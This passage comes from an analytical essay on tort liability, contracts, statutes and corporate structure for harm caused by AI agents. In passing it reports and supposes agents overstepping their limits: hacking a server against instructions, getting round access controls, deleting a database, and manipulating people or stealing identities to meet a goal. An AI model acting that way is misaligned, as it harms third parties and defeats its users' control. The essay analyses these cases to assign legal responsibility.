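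Foreseeability also affects which losses the victims can recover. The type of harm has to be foreseeable, but the exact way it happened does not. IMDA gives the example of a trading agent that steals from other people's accounts. Its owner might not have foreseen theft, but did foresee financial loss, at least from bad trades. By that reasoning, Alice's agent caused a foreseeable type of loss. The opposing argument is that financial loss from a break-in is a different type from the cost of a wrongly booked class, and that hacking was an abnormal escalation for a personal assistant. The outcome could depend on how broadly the judge describes the type of harm.

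Some members of the working group argued that everyone now knows agents behave unpredictably, so anyone who releases one has foreseen that it may do something unexpected. Others thought foreseeability would remain a problem without a defined type of harm, which has become easier to define since the paper appeared in May. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Dickinson Wright reports that OpenAI has notified "dozens of third parties" about its agents' conduct, which included getting round access controls. A developer would now struggle to argue that an agent hacking a server to finish a task was unforeseeable.

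The victims then have to show that someone breached the duty of care.

| Party | What it controls | What a court might expect | Its likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training and built-in safeguards | Train the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts; disclose known gaps | No method yet makes a general-purpose model fully reliable |
| Maker of the browser tool | How the tool carries out clicks | Block websites known to be harmful | The tool did what the agent told it to do |
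| Company Y | The agent's design, testing and approval features | Test how often the agent ignores instructions; build in human approval | It warned users that the agent may act unexpectedly |
| Alice | Her instructions and supervision | What a reasonable non-technical user would do | She told the agent to ask first |

Alice has the strongest defence, because to prevent the harm she would have had to stay awake and watch the agent, which defeats the purpose of having one. Y's defence looks weaker, because the only approval rule in the story is a sentence in Alice's instructions, which the agent could disregard. Y could have built software that stopped the agent whenever a document was unavailable. Software that recognised an attack from a series of ordinary clicks would have been harder to build, and a court would need expert evidence on what was feasible.

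Hawthorne (2026) notes in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* that leaders of prominent AI companies have recently admitted that even the most sophisticated safeguards may not stop agents from taking unauthorised actions that harm third parties. This admission helps victims prove that the harm was foreseeable, but it also helps defendants argue that no reasonable precaution would have prevented it. The victims' best reply is that releasing such an agent for general use was itself careless, but few courts will want to find that about a product in wide use.

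Finally, the victims must prove causation, usually by showing that the loss would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. The agent's conduct came from the model's training, Y's design and Alice's instructions together. Suppose the evidence shows that exactly one of them caused the loss, with a 40% chance that it was the training, 35% the design and 25% the instructions. The victims must prove their case against each defendant on the balance of probabilities, which means more than 50%, so they would lose against all three even though one of them caused the loss. Some courts have relaxed the rule in exceptional cases.

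The agent's log might help. It suggests that better instructions from Alice would have made no difference, since the agent did not follow the ones it had. But such logs are unreliable, and most of the other evidence belongs to the companies. Some members of the working group thought a claimant would find it nearly impossible to show what had gone wrong inside a trained model. Others thought courts had coped with difficult evidence before.

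An AI acting by itself need not break the chain of causation. According to the UKJT, a developer or deployer could be liable for harm from an AI's autonomous actions unless the harm was unforeseeable, but is unlikely to be liable when a bad actor misuses the AI. The identity thieves complicate this because they chose to commit crimes after the leak. Still, preventing such crimes is the main reason to keep personal data secure, so a court might well hold the careless party liable for them.

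IMDA's working group accepted that the break-in might have happened even though all the parties took reasonable care. In that case, Z and the victims of identity theft would bear their own losses under negligence law.

### Should the party best able to prevent the harm pay?

A common answer is that the loss should fall on the party that could have prevented it most cheaply, since this gives that party a reason to prevent it. The economist and judge Guido Calabresi developed this idea in 1970. IMDA's working group makes a similar proposal, that responsibility should follow each party's control, access to information and proximity to end users.

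Suppose 10,000 businesses use the same agent, and each business has a 1% chance a year that the agent sends personal data to the wrong person, which does €10,000 of harm. The expected harm is €100 a year per business, or €1 million in total. The system provider could prevent the leaks by changing the product, which would cost €300,000. The deployers could also prevent them by each spending €80 of staff time on restricting the agent's access, which would cost €800,000 in total. The provider can prevent the leaks for less, so it should pay for the harm they cause.

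If only 500 businesses used the agent, the expected harm would fall to €50,000, and a €300,000 fix would no longer be worth making. The deployers could still prevent the leaks for €40,000, so they should pay. Who should pay therefore depends on the size of the market, even if nobody behaves differently.

The calculation also needs a failure rate, and the wholesaler's 300 orders are too few to estimate one precisely. The developer and the system provider may know more, because they hear about failures at many customers. IMDA's working group therefore suggests that developers disclose worrying behaviour they see in training, so that deployers can guard against it. A developer that does not disclose a known weakness cannot easily argue that deployers should have prevented the harm.

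PocketOS is a harder test because the easiest precaution was probably for its cloud provider, Railway, to delay the deletion by 48 hours. PocketOS could have kept the token out of the agent's reach, and Anthropic or Cursor could perhaps have made the agent less likely to use it. If only the best-placed party had to pay, the others would have less reason to take precautions that were nearly as easy. Courts can divide the loss among several careless parties, which suits cases involving AI agents better than holding one party liable.

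The principle works well for dividing a loss among companies, which can afford to argue about it and have most of the evidence, but badly as a test that victims must pass before anyone pays them. The wholesaler's shoppers cannot tell whether a leak came from the model's training or from a careless setting, but they can tell whose delivery list it was. The wholesaler chose to use the agent for purchasing, decided which files it could read and benefits from its work, so it is a sensible party to answer to them first, as long as it can then recover a fair share from the companies above it in the supply chain.

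### What contracts can shift

That recovery depends on the terms the wholesaler agreed to. The law firm Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest AI companies has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" if its AI makes a mistake. The firm sees businesses as caught between such terms and legislators who want to increase liability for AI agents.

Suppose a court holds the wholesaler and the system provider liable to the shoppers for €100,000, and finds the provider 60% responsible. In many countries, the shoppers could collect the full sum from either company. If they collected it from the wholesaler, the wholesaler could normally recover €60,000 from the provider. If the wholesaler had agreed to be solely responsible, it would probably bear all €100,000. If it had also promised to cover the provider's losses (an indemnity), it would have to reimburse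 the provider even when the shoppers had sued the provider instead.

The shoppers receive €100,000 in every case because a contract normally binds only those who made it, a rule called privity, and the shoppers never agreed that the provider should escape liability. Under the same rule, if the provider had promised the wholesaler to encrypt all personal data, the shoppers generally could not sue on that promise.

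Disclaimers can still affect outsiders indirectly. Singapore's courts consider the contracts around a dispute when they decide whether a duty of care exists, and IMDA's working group thought that a disclaimer like Y's might limit the duty or prevent it from arising. That makes sense for Alice, who could have read the terms, but there is little reason to apply it to strangers whose documents were on the same server.

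Some statutes, including Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act, also limit disclaimers between the parties themselves. The working group proposed that developers should not overstate their agents' reliability and then rely on sweeping disclaimers. A wholesaler with little bargaining power may not get the "solely responsible" clause removed, but it could ask for a narrower one that leaves the provider liable for failures the provider knew about. It could also ask for access to the agent's logs after an incident, because without them it could not prove the provider's share of the responsibility.

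### New laws and abandoned ones

The UKJT concludes that English judges can deal with harm from AI by extending existing law in small steps. It expects strict liability for defective products to matter for AI mainly when the AI is part of a physical product, such as a household appliance.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, and it counts software as a product. IMDA notes that the directive covers AI systems placed on the EU market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules, although a substantial modification can turn an existing product into a new one. An agent first sold in October 2026 might therefore come under the new rules if the provider later replaced its model.

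The directive also lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The court can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Manufacturers cannot use a contract to exclude their liability to the injured person.

Yet the directive would do little for the victims in IMDA's case. Only natural persons can claim, so Z would get nothing. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that is not used professionally. It does not cover money lost to identity thieves after a leak. Alice might have had a claim if the assistant had deleted her family photographs, but PocketOS would have had none, because it used its database for business.

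The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. Once a claimant had proved that a defendant broke a relevant duty of care, it would also have let courts presume that the breach caused the AI's output. That presumption would have helped the victims in IMDA's case with causation, but they would still have had to prove the duty and the breach. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claimants who cannot use the Product Liability Directive must therefore rely on the member states' negligence laws, which differ.

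In the United States, no federal statute specifically covers harm from AI agents. Victims of hacking can sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if they lost at least $5,000, but generally only over intentional access. *Panel* (Keith, 2026) describes a congressional panel in October where speakers expected liability to be hardest to establish when several parties had modified an open model or when nobody had intended the agent's act. The speakers also warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent because its agent broke the law.

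Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to close that gap with the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers who knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop them.

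Recklessness is a state of mind, so it is odd to make liability depend on an agent's recklessness. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley describes the aim more clearly, as liability for users who deploy agents recklessly. He also invokes the principle "if you break it, you pay for it", but under the bill a developer with reasonable safeguards would pay nothing, however much damage its agent did. In IMDA's case, Alice would not be liable, and Y's liability would again depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable.

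The bill is at an early stage. The senators announced it in a press release from Hawley on 1 October, carried by Targeted News Service, while *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that they had introduced it. On 9 November, Dickinson Wright was still writing about what would happen "if it passes". *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) reports that a House Democrat has also floated a draft bill to make it easier to sue AI developers. President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, so Americans harmed by an AI agent will probably have to rely on state law and older federal statutes for some time.

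## Fault or strict liability for an unproven system

Under state law, most people harmed by an AI agent in the United States would have to claim negligence. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that negligence is the only kind of tort liability (liability for civil wrongs other than breach of contract) that clearly applies to AI developers there. The standards for careful driving are familiar, but nobody has settled how a reasonable business would use a purchasing agent that is eight weeks old. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a policy report on harm from AI agents, calls the lack of clear standards a major barrier to claims.

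Suppose the wholesaler's agent saves €30 on each order but occasionally makes a mistake, such as emailing the delivery list to a stranger, that costs outsiders €4,000 and the wholesaler nothing. The agent is worth using only if this happens on fewer than 0.75% of orders, the rate at which the expected harm equals the €30 saving. At 1%, the expected harm is €40 an order, and at 0.5% it is €20.

Suppose also that the 300 orders contain no such mistake. The chance of this is about 5% for an agent with a 1% error rate and about 22% for one with a 0.5% rate, so the record is about four and a half times as likely under the lower rate. But a manager who began 85% sure that the rate was 1% rather than 0.5% should still expect the agent to do net harm.

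A court would have the same difficulty deciding what care the wholesaler owed. Suppose an employee's check costs €20 an order and catches 70% of mistakes. At a 1% error rate, the check prevents an average of €28 of harm per order, so a reasonable firm would pay for it, but at 0.5% it prevents only €14 and the firm could reasonably drop it. The court could not determine the true rate from the mistake that led to the lawsuit, because one mistake in 301 orders is still more than twice as likely at 0.5% as at 1%.

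### Care and the level of activity

Even if a court knew the error rate, a negligence rule would solve only part of the problem. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) distinguished how carefully people do something from how much they do it, which he called the level of activity. Under negligence, a driver who takes due care pays nothing to a pedestrian he hits. He has no financial reason to consider pedestrians when deciding how much to drive, so he may take trips that matter little to him. Under strict liability he pays for every accident, so he drives only when the trip is worth more to him than the harm he can expect to cause.

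When businesses harm strangers, the liability rule affects their prices. If careful taxi firms owe nothing for accidents, their fares leave out the cost of accidents, so people take too many taxis.

At a 1% error rate, a careful wholesaler would pay for the employee's check and keep €10 of the €30 saving on each order. The check misses 30% of mistakes, and these missed mistakes cost outsiders an average of €12 an order. Under negligence, the wholesaler pays nothing for this harm because it has taken reasonable care, so it keeps using the agent even though the harm exceeds its gain by an average of €2 an order. Under strict liability, it would lose €2 an order with the check and €10 without it, so it would go back to buying by hand. At a 0.5% error rate, it would keep the agent under strict liability, because it would gain €10 an order without the check even after paying for all the harm.

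In practice, the wholesaler has to act on what it believes about the error rate. The three managers who started with different expectations still disagree after 300 clean orders. The confident one expects about €3 of harm per order, the one with no prior opinion €13 and the sceptic €100. Under strict liability, only the sceptic would refuse to use the agent. Strict liability cannot make up for the short record, and it will not stop wrongly confident firms from using the agent.

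Strict liability does give a wholesaler a reason to find out the agent's true error rate. If the wholesaler thought the two error rates equally likely before the trial, then after 300 clean orders there is still an 18% chance that the rate is 1% and the agent loses €10 an order. At 2,000 orders a year, knowing the true rate would be worth about €3,600 a year to a strictly liable wholesaler, but nothing to one that has met the standard of care and so owes nothing at either rate.

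Shavell's model assumes that lawsuits cost nothing. Its result also depends on the firm being able to pay damages, which many small system providers cannot do.

### Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, wants strict liability for the developers of the most advanced AI models. Mistakes by these models could do far more damage than a purchasing agent's. People who reject his conclusion usually dispute only one or two of his argument's several premises.

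Weil (2025) points out in *The Case for AI Liability* that customers hurt by an AI system can move to a competitor or demand compensation, but third parties have no such leverage. Developers therefore spend too little on protecting third parties.

Weil's next premise in *Your AI Breaks It?* is that negligence law will not correct this, because courts ask narrow questions. In his example, a driver hits someone with an SUV, and the court asks whether the driver was drunk, speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have done. Weil expects courts to ask similarly narrow questions of AI developers, checking only whether they carried out the usual training and testing. If so, a developer would probably escape liability when someone got round its safeguards and ran a huge scam, even if its engineers had known that the safeguards were unlikely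 to hold.

This is a prediction about how judges will rule, since the definition of negligence allows a court to find that releasing the model was itself careless. Ramakrishnan values negligence for that breadth. Weil is probably right about the usual case, because a ruling against the release of one model would cast doubt on many similar products.

Weil also argues that the usual precautions are not enough. Nobody yet knows how to make advanced models reliably safe, so a developer can follow every best practice and still release something dangerous. Sometimes the developer should delay the release. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he told Filan that a developer who saw a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction should hold a model back for six months if better tools for inspecting it were on the way.

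Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that developers are better placed than regulators to judge the risks of AI, and that liability works even when people disagree about how large those risks are. A regulator has to settle that disagreement before it writes a rule, while a court only has to decide who pays for harm that has happened. He therefore opposes Ramakrishnan and two co-authors, who see tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives.

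American courts already impose strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Weil would extend this doctrine to the creation of powerful AI systems that nobody fully understands. A purchasing agent is much less dangerous than dynamite. Weil told Filan that a court would have to look at each firm in the supply chain, apply strict liability to those whose own step was abnormally dangerous and judge the rest by negligence. The wholesaler would probably be judged by negligence, although Shavell's argument applies to it just as well.

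### Punitive damages for near misses

Strict liability cannot deter a harm so large that nobody could pay for it. If an AI system killed a million people, its developer would go bankrupt long before it had compensated the families, so a developer has no financial reason to care whether a disaster would kill one million people or two. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from such cases.

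He would therefore make developers pay for the risk when a smaller harm reveals it. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial fails to find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. Nobody wanted the system to behave this way. A more capable system with the same fault might have behaved well until it could do something much worse. The court would award the victims their losses and add punitive damages for the catastrophe that could have happened.

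Weil would base that sum on the probability of each catastrophe multiplied by its size. In the example he gives Filan, a system has one chance in 10,000 of causing a million deaths and one in a million of wiping out humanity. Those risks amount to about 100 and 8,000 expected deaths. At $10 million a life, roughly the value American regulators use, the total is about $81 billion. Weil would spread it over all the smaller cases that courts could hear.

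Nearly all of that total comes from the chance of extinction, which nobody can measure. If the chance were one in ten million, the sum would be about $9 billion. Weil answers that experts would testify on both sides, and that juries need only be right on average, because developers respond to what they expect to pay. But there may be too few such cases to tell whether juries' estimates were consistently too high or too low.

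The scheme also depends on there being many near misses for each catastrophe. Weil understands that the largest insurance policies pay about $10 billion. If 1,000 near misses came before each catastrophe and each could cost a developer that much, punitive damages could cover a disaster of $10 trillion, or about a million deaths. With ten near misses, the damages could cover only about 10,000 deaths. Weil accepts that society would then need another measure, such as official approval before release.

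Developers might also learn to prevent the near misses without reducing the larger danger. Weil concedes this in a LessWrong discussion, *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. He wants punitive damages to depend heavily on whether the precautions that would have prevented the small harm would also have reduced the large one. Current American law is also an obstacle, because it allows punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far they can exceed the victim's losses.

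### Objections to strict liability

Mark Geistfeld, a New York University law professor who leads the drafting of a project on civil liability for AI, objects that strict liability could leave potential victims worse off. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, he accepts that proving negligence against an opaque system will often be infeasible, and that many scholars therefore favour strict liability for businesses that sell AI (Geistfeld, 2026). But many victims already have their own cover, such as health insurance, and strict liability makes businesses insure the same injuries again and add the cost to their prices. If the second layer of insurance cost the public €300,000 a year to run and the rule prevented only €200,000 of harm, the people it was meant to protect would be worse off.

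That argument is strong for bodily injury in countries where most people have health insurance. It is weaker for the harm that office agents tend to cause. Health insurance does not repay a shopper whose savings a fraudster has taken, and many people have no policy that does. An outsider who never buys from the firm can also gain from its liability without paying its higher prices. For customers who do pay twice, courts could reduce the damages by the amount their own insurers have paid. How much harm strict liability would prevent is unknown, and nobody can yet estimate it for a system with a short record.

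Another objection to strict liability is moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when someone else will pay. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, notes that strict liability weakens victims' incentives. Courts can reduce the problem by refusing or cutting compensation for careless victims, but Shavell showed that this does not remove it. For example, pedestrians would cross the road carefully but still walk too many miles. He proved that no rule based on care and harm can make both sides choose the right level of activity, because each would have to bear the whole loss.

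Where one side can do little about the risk, the other should bear it. Shoppers have no say in how the wholesaler stores a delivery list, so making the wholesaler pay hardly reduces the care they take. A supplier that receives an order for 100 times the usual quantity can call to check, and a court should hold it against the supplier if it ships the goods without asking.

Critics also fear that strict liability would allow unlimited claims. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a digital wallet and steal from it. Under a completely general rule of strict liability, the developer would have to pay for the theft, which he thinks almost no court would accept. This objection is weaker against Weil's rule, which covers only foreseeable harm that arises from what makes the activity dangerous. But even under Weil's rule, lawyers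 would spend years arguing over which abilities are dangerous and which are ordinarily useful.

The broadest worry is that liability will slow innovation. In his 2025 Hyperdimensional essay *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Dean Ball argues that new technologies in America tend to thrive where something limits liability, citing Covid vaccines, rocket launches and, above all, software. Weil replies that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, developers can pay for the harm and still make money. Liability would slow them only when the expected harm came close to the benefits, which is when society should want them to slow down.

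Weil's reply assumes that the developer collects the benefits. Suppose the wholesaler's agent has a 1% error rate, saves the wholesaler €30 an order, and gives other people €15 of benefit an order through cheaper goods and faster payment. Society gains €45 and loses €40, so the agent is worth using. A strictly liable wholesaler would compare only €30 with €40 and switch it off. Ramakrishnan's argument for negligence relies on such outside benefits. They are probably small for a purchasing agent, because the wholesaler and its customers can share the savings through prices, and larger for a general-purpose model. On this point, the case for strict liability is stronger against companies that use agents than against the developers Weil has in mind.

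Ball prefers contracts to lawsuits. He proposes that AI systems negotiate terms for each business use, including compensation for third parties, and that AI companies be shielded from tort claims. One reader replied that this misses the central question of what a negligent developer owes an injured person who has no contract with it. Ball admits that contracts would not cover catastrophes. He also doubts that liability alone would do much about them, because managers tend to avoid thinking about such extreme losses. That doubt applies equally to Weil's punitive damages.

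### Middle courses

Several proposals fall between negligence and full strict liability. A cap limits what a strictly liable firm pays. A presumption of fault makes the firm prove that it was careful. A safe harbour protects a firm that has met set conditions, such as passing an audit. A no-fault fund pays victims from a levy on everyone who uses AI agents. The table applies each to the wholesaler, assuming that it knows its error rate is 1%. The fund would need the €25 levy if a quarter of agents had that error rate and the rest had one of 0.5%.

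| Rule | What the wholesaler does | Its gain per order | Loss left with outsiders per order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Uses the agent, with the check | €10 | €12 |
| Full strict liability | Buys by hand | €0 | €0 |
| Strict liability, capped at €2,500 per mistake | Uses the agent, no check | €5 | €15 |
| Presumption of fault | Uses the agent, with the check, and keeps proof | €10 | €12 |
| Safe harbour, if auditors do not require the check | Uses the agent, no check | €30 less the cost of the audit | €40 |
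| No-fault fund with a €25 levy | Uses the agent, no check | €5 | €0 |

Any liability cap below €3,000 per mistake would make this agent profitable at an error rate that does net harm. Weil opposes caps for that reason. The United States has capped liability for nuclear accidents since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, and he thinks such a scheme makes sense only if its main purpose is to compensate victims. He adds that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe but don't yet know how to do the same for advanced AI.

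Presumptions would help victims most where the firm holds all the evidence. Haykel suggests presuming the developer liable if a victim shows that the harm came from an agent's departure from industry best practice or published reliability methods. Where no standards exist, the developer would have to prove that it had reasonable safeguards. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from the behaviour alone if a model plainly malfunctioned, and describes a stronger version in which the firm must then disprove carelessness. The tribunal in the Air Canada case did something similar. But a wholesaler that can prove it took care is again subject only to ordinary negligence, so it can ignore the harm that careful use still causes.

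Two American bills from 2025 would have created safe harbours for AI developers. California's SB 813, as Haykel describes it, would have let the state's attorney general license private bodies to certify developers, and given certified developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage. The federal RISE Act would have protected developers when licensed professionals such as doctors relied on their systems, if the developers published details of how those systems work and fail. Haykel warns that private certifiers would compete for clients by being lenient, that an audit could be out of date within weeks, and that the attorney general might lack the expertise to notice.

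A simpler difficulty with an unproven system is that an auditor who runs 300 tests without a failure learns no more about its error rate than the wholesaler learned from 300 orders. A safe harbour based on that audit would leave outsiders bearing any risk that the tests were too few to detect.

A no-fault fund is best for victims, because they are compensated without having to prove anything. But it charges careless and careful firms the same unless the levy depends on each firm's record, and those records are too short to base a levy on. In the table, the wholesaler gains €5 an order while its agent does €10 more harm than good.

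Another option is to limit strict liability to high-risk uses, but these would be hard to define. The purchasing agent seems harmless when it buys stationery, for example, but it becomes riskier if someone connects it to a file of home addresses. The data and systems an agent can access are a better test of risk than the industry it is used in.

A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped to design, SB 358, would make an AI developer liable for some harmful conduct by an agent, however careful the developer had been. The victim would have to show that the conduct would have been a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any firm that adapted the model had intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. Weil's example is an agent that a user tells to start a profitable internet business, and which secretly steals people's identities to do it.

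This would close much of the gap that the wholesaler's shoppers face when an agent sends the email instead of a careless employee. It would also exclude Ramakrishnan's programming tutor, since teaching someone to code is not a tort. The bill would still apply negligence to any user who could have foreseen the harm, so the wholesaler could keep using an agent that did slightly more harm than good.

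### Whether the rule should ease as the record grows

There is a reasonable case for starting with strict liability and relaxing it later. As systems build up records, courts learn what careful firms do, and victims find it easier to show that a firm was careless. After 3,000 clean orders, the wholesaler's error rate is probably below 0.1%, so the agent causes an average of at most about €4 of harm per order and is clearly worth using. American law may relax strict liability without anyone deciding that it should, because courts generally reserve it for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, and AI agents are quickly becoming common. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) objects to the requirement that the activity be uncommon, under which a firm's strict liability could end as more people became exposed to the risk.

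But strict liability already costs less as a system improves. A wholesaler whose agent saves €30 an order and causes €4 of harm keeps €26 after compensating every victim, so it has little need for a more lenient rule. Few systems would stay in use long enough to qualify for one anyway, since the wholesaler would take 80 weeks to reach 3,000 orders.

Herbosch argues that the law should consider how far a system may improve as well as how it performs now, because an agent cannot improve much if nobody dares to use it. This could support the opposite order, with leniency first. Yet the provider gains most from what the agent learns from its mistakes, so it can reasonably be asked to compensate the people harmed by them.

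New versions are the main difficulty for any rule that eases with time. In the earlier example, a 10% chance that a replacement model had a new flaw raised the expected error rate from 0.33% to about 0.8%. At €4,000 a mistake, that raised the expected harm from about €13 an order to about €32, which is more than the agent saves. If the easier rule carried over to the new model, a careful wholesaler could switch at once and outsiders would bear the risk of the flaw. Any relaxation should therefore apply to only one version.

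Whoever chose the change should then pay for harm during the new model's early months. If the wholesaler upgrades to save money, it should pay. If the developer withdraws the old model or redirects requests to a new one, the developer should pay, because the wholesaler had no real choice and the developer knows far more about what has changed. Victims could still claim from the wholesaler, which would recover the money from the developer, but a contract making the wholesaler "solely responsible" would prevent that recovery unless the law overrode it. The wholesaler needs about 400 orders without an error, or ten and a half weeks, to show that a new model's error rate is below the break-even 0.75%. Sixty days' notice gives it time for about 330.

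## Making sure that someone can pay

A rule that makes a company pay for harm works only if the company has the money. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay what a court orders. A small system provider may be judgment-proof unintentionally, and a larger company can deliberately make itself so.

### When the harm exceeds the assets

Suppose the wholesaler sets up a subsidiary, a separate company that it owns, with €500,000 to run the purchasing agent. Each year there is a 1% chance that the agent does €5 million of harm to outsiders, for example by exposing the records of every shopper. The expected harm is €50,000 a year. But the subsidiary cannot lose more than the €500,000 it has, so its expected loss is only €5,000 a year.

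A €20,000 precaution, such as software that keeps the agent away from customer files, would halve the risk. It would prevent €25,000 of expected harm, so society would gain from it, but the subsidiary will not buy it because it would save the subsidiary only €2,500. Under strict liability, the subsidiary would recover the cost only if it had at least €4 million to lose.

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) showed that such companies also take on activities they should avoid. Suppose the agent saves the subsidiary €30,000 a year, but running it costs society €45,000 a year even with the precaution, so nobody should use it. The subsidiary would still gain €25,000 a year by running it without the precaution.

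A shortage of assets also weakens the case for strict liability over negligence. Under strict liability, taking care only lowers a company's chance of having to pay, while under negligence a careful company owes nothing. The subsidiary would therefore buy the precaution under negligence if it had €2 million to lose, but would need €4 million under strict liability. With only €500,000, it would not buy the precaution under either rule. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* reaches the opposite ranking when care costs money instead of effort, so the comparison depends on the details of the model.

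The subsidiary will not buy insurance voluntarily either. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses that he would never have paid. For the subsidiary, the proportion is nine-tenths, because a fair premium for €5 million of cover would be €50,000 a year, while its expected loss without insurance is €5,000.

### How easily a company can arrange this

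Suppose the wholesaler has €6 million of its own. If it ran the agent itself, it would buy the precaution and expect to pay €45,000 a year, including compensation. Moving the agent into the subsidiary cuts its expected cost to €5,000 a year, but outsiders then bear an average of €45,000 a year in uncompensated harm.

Even an honest wholesaler of AI agents may be unable to pay for the harm they cause, because new companies seldom have much money and limited liability protects their owners. Shavell noted in 1986 that Delaware required no minimum capital and that Kentucky had abolished its $1,000 requirement. A start-up that sells agents to thousands of businesses could easily have less money than one serious failure would cost.

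The subsidiary may still protect the wholesaler less than its managers expect. If the wholesaler's own staff carelessly gave the agent the delivery list, the shoppers could sue the wholesaler. In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), the UK Supreme Court allowed Zambian villagers to pursue a claim against the English parent of a mining company they accused of polluting their water, because the parent had arguably become involved in managing the mine. A wholesaler that writes the agent's instructions and sets its authority limits would run a similar risk. One that leaves its subsidiary alone would have a better defence, which unfortunately gives it a reason not to supervise an unproven system.

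### When courts look behind the company

Courts sometimes disregard the separation between a company and its owners. Thompson's *Piercing the Corporate Veil* describes this as a judge-made exception that holds a shareholder responsible for the company's acts. Typical grounds are that the owner used the company as a sham, emptied its accounts or gave it far too little money for its business (undercapitalisation).

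The shoppers would argue that €500,000 was too little for a company whose agent could do €5 million of harm. The wholesaler would reply that the agent had completed 300 orders without a serious error and that nobody had reason to expect such a loss. A short record makes that reply more plausible, even though such a record is weak evidence that the agent is safe.

American courts accept such claims fairly often when they decide them. FBT Gibbons' *Alter Ego Piercing the Mists of Metaphor* cites one study that found a success rate of about 32% in cases from 1990 to 2008, and another that found about 49% in 2,908 cases going back centuries. Both rates cover only decided claims, and few people who lose money to an insolvent company ever bring one. Boyd and Hoffman (2010), in *Disputing Limited Liability*, add that the rates also depend on which cases are fought. They conclude that a defendant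 can do "very little, apart from being very big" to protect itself.

In the larger study, *Veil-Piercing*, Oh (2010) found that claims succeeded more often in tort than in contract, which helps outsiders who never chose to deal with the company. But individual shareholders ran a greater risk of liability than corporate groups. A founder who owns a start-up may therefore be more exposed than a wholesaler that owns a subsidiary, although the wholesaler usually has more money.

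The most successful claims in Oh's data involved fraud or misrepresentation. The law professor Franklin Gevurtz examined more than 300 recent decisions in which American courts had held the owners liable. In about three-quarters of them, the court could reasonably have found that the owners had deceived creditors or improperly taken assets out of the company. A parent that openly gives its subsidiary €500,000, does not mislead creditors and takes nothing back would avoid both grounds.

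Texas goes further for claims connected with a company's contracts. According to SMU's *Texas Business Court Rejects Delaware-Style Veil Piercing, Enforces Texas’ Statutory Standard*, undercapitalisation is irrelevant under the state's statute, and the claimant must show actual fraud and a personal benefit to the owner. That rule would affect the subsidiary's suppliers more than the shoppers, who have no contract with it.

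English law is narrower still. In the leading case, *Prest v Petrodel Resources Limited and others* (2013), a divorcing husband's companies held valuable properties. According to New Law Journal, Lord Sumption said that a court may look behind a company when someone deliberately evades an existing legal obligation by interposing a company he controls. The UK Supreme Court ordered the companies to transfer the properties to the wife, but on other grounds.

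The wholesaler's subsidiary would exist before the agent harmed anyone, so the wholesaler would not be evading an existing obligation to the shoppers. Solicitors Journal concludes that asking an English court to look behind a company will fail in almost all cases, and it repeats Lord Clarke's warning that extending the principle would not be easy. The shoppers could probably recover only the €500,000.

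### Companies with no human owner

In 2015, the American law professor Shawn Bayern argued that existing law allows software to run a company that has no human owner. His method uses a limited liability company (LLC), an American type of company whose owners, called members, can write most of its rules. A founder creates the LLC, adopts an agreement that it will act as the software decides, transfers assets to it and then withdraws, leaving it with no members. The software is still not a legal person, but the company is, so the company can own property, sign contracts and defend lawsuits.

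The obvious legal objection is that many American states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days. Bayern thinks founders could avoid this, for example by having two such companies own each other. Courts have had few chances to decide whether he is right.

Lynn LoPucki, also a law professor, accepted in 2018 that such companies were possible and thought them dangerous. He expected them to do best in crime, because nobody can imprison software and a human accomplice is often the weak point of a criminal business. States and countries also compete to register companies, so a ban in one might only drive algorithmic companies elsewhere.

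A company without owners gives people harmed by an unproven system someone to sue, but it can pay them only from what the founder left or the software has earned. Kanojia makes a similar objection in *Fiduciary Black Boxes* to giving AI systems legal personality, which he calls a "liability sink". The people who decided to use the system would be further removed from the consequences.

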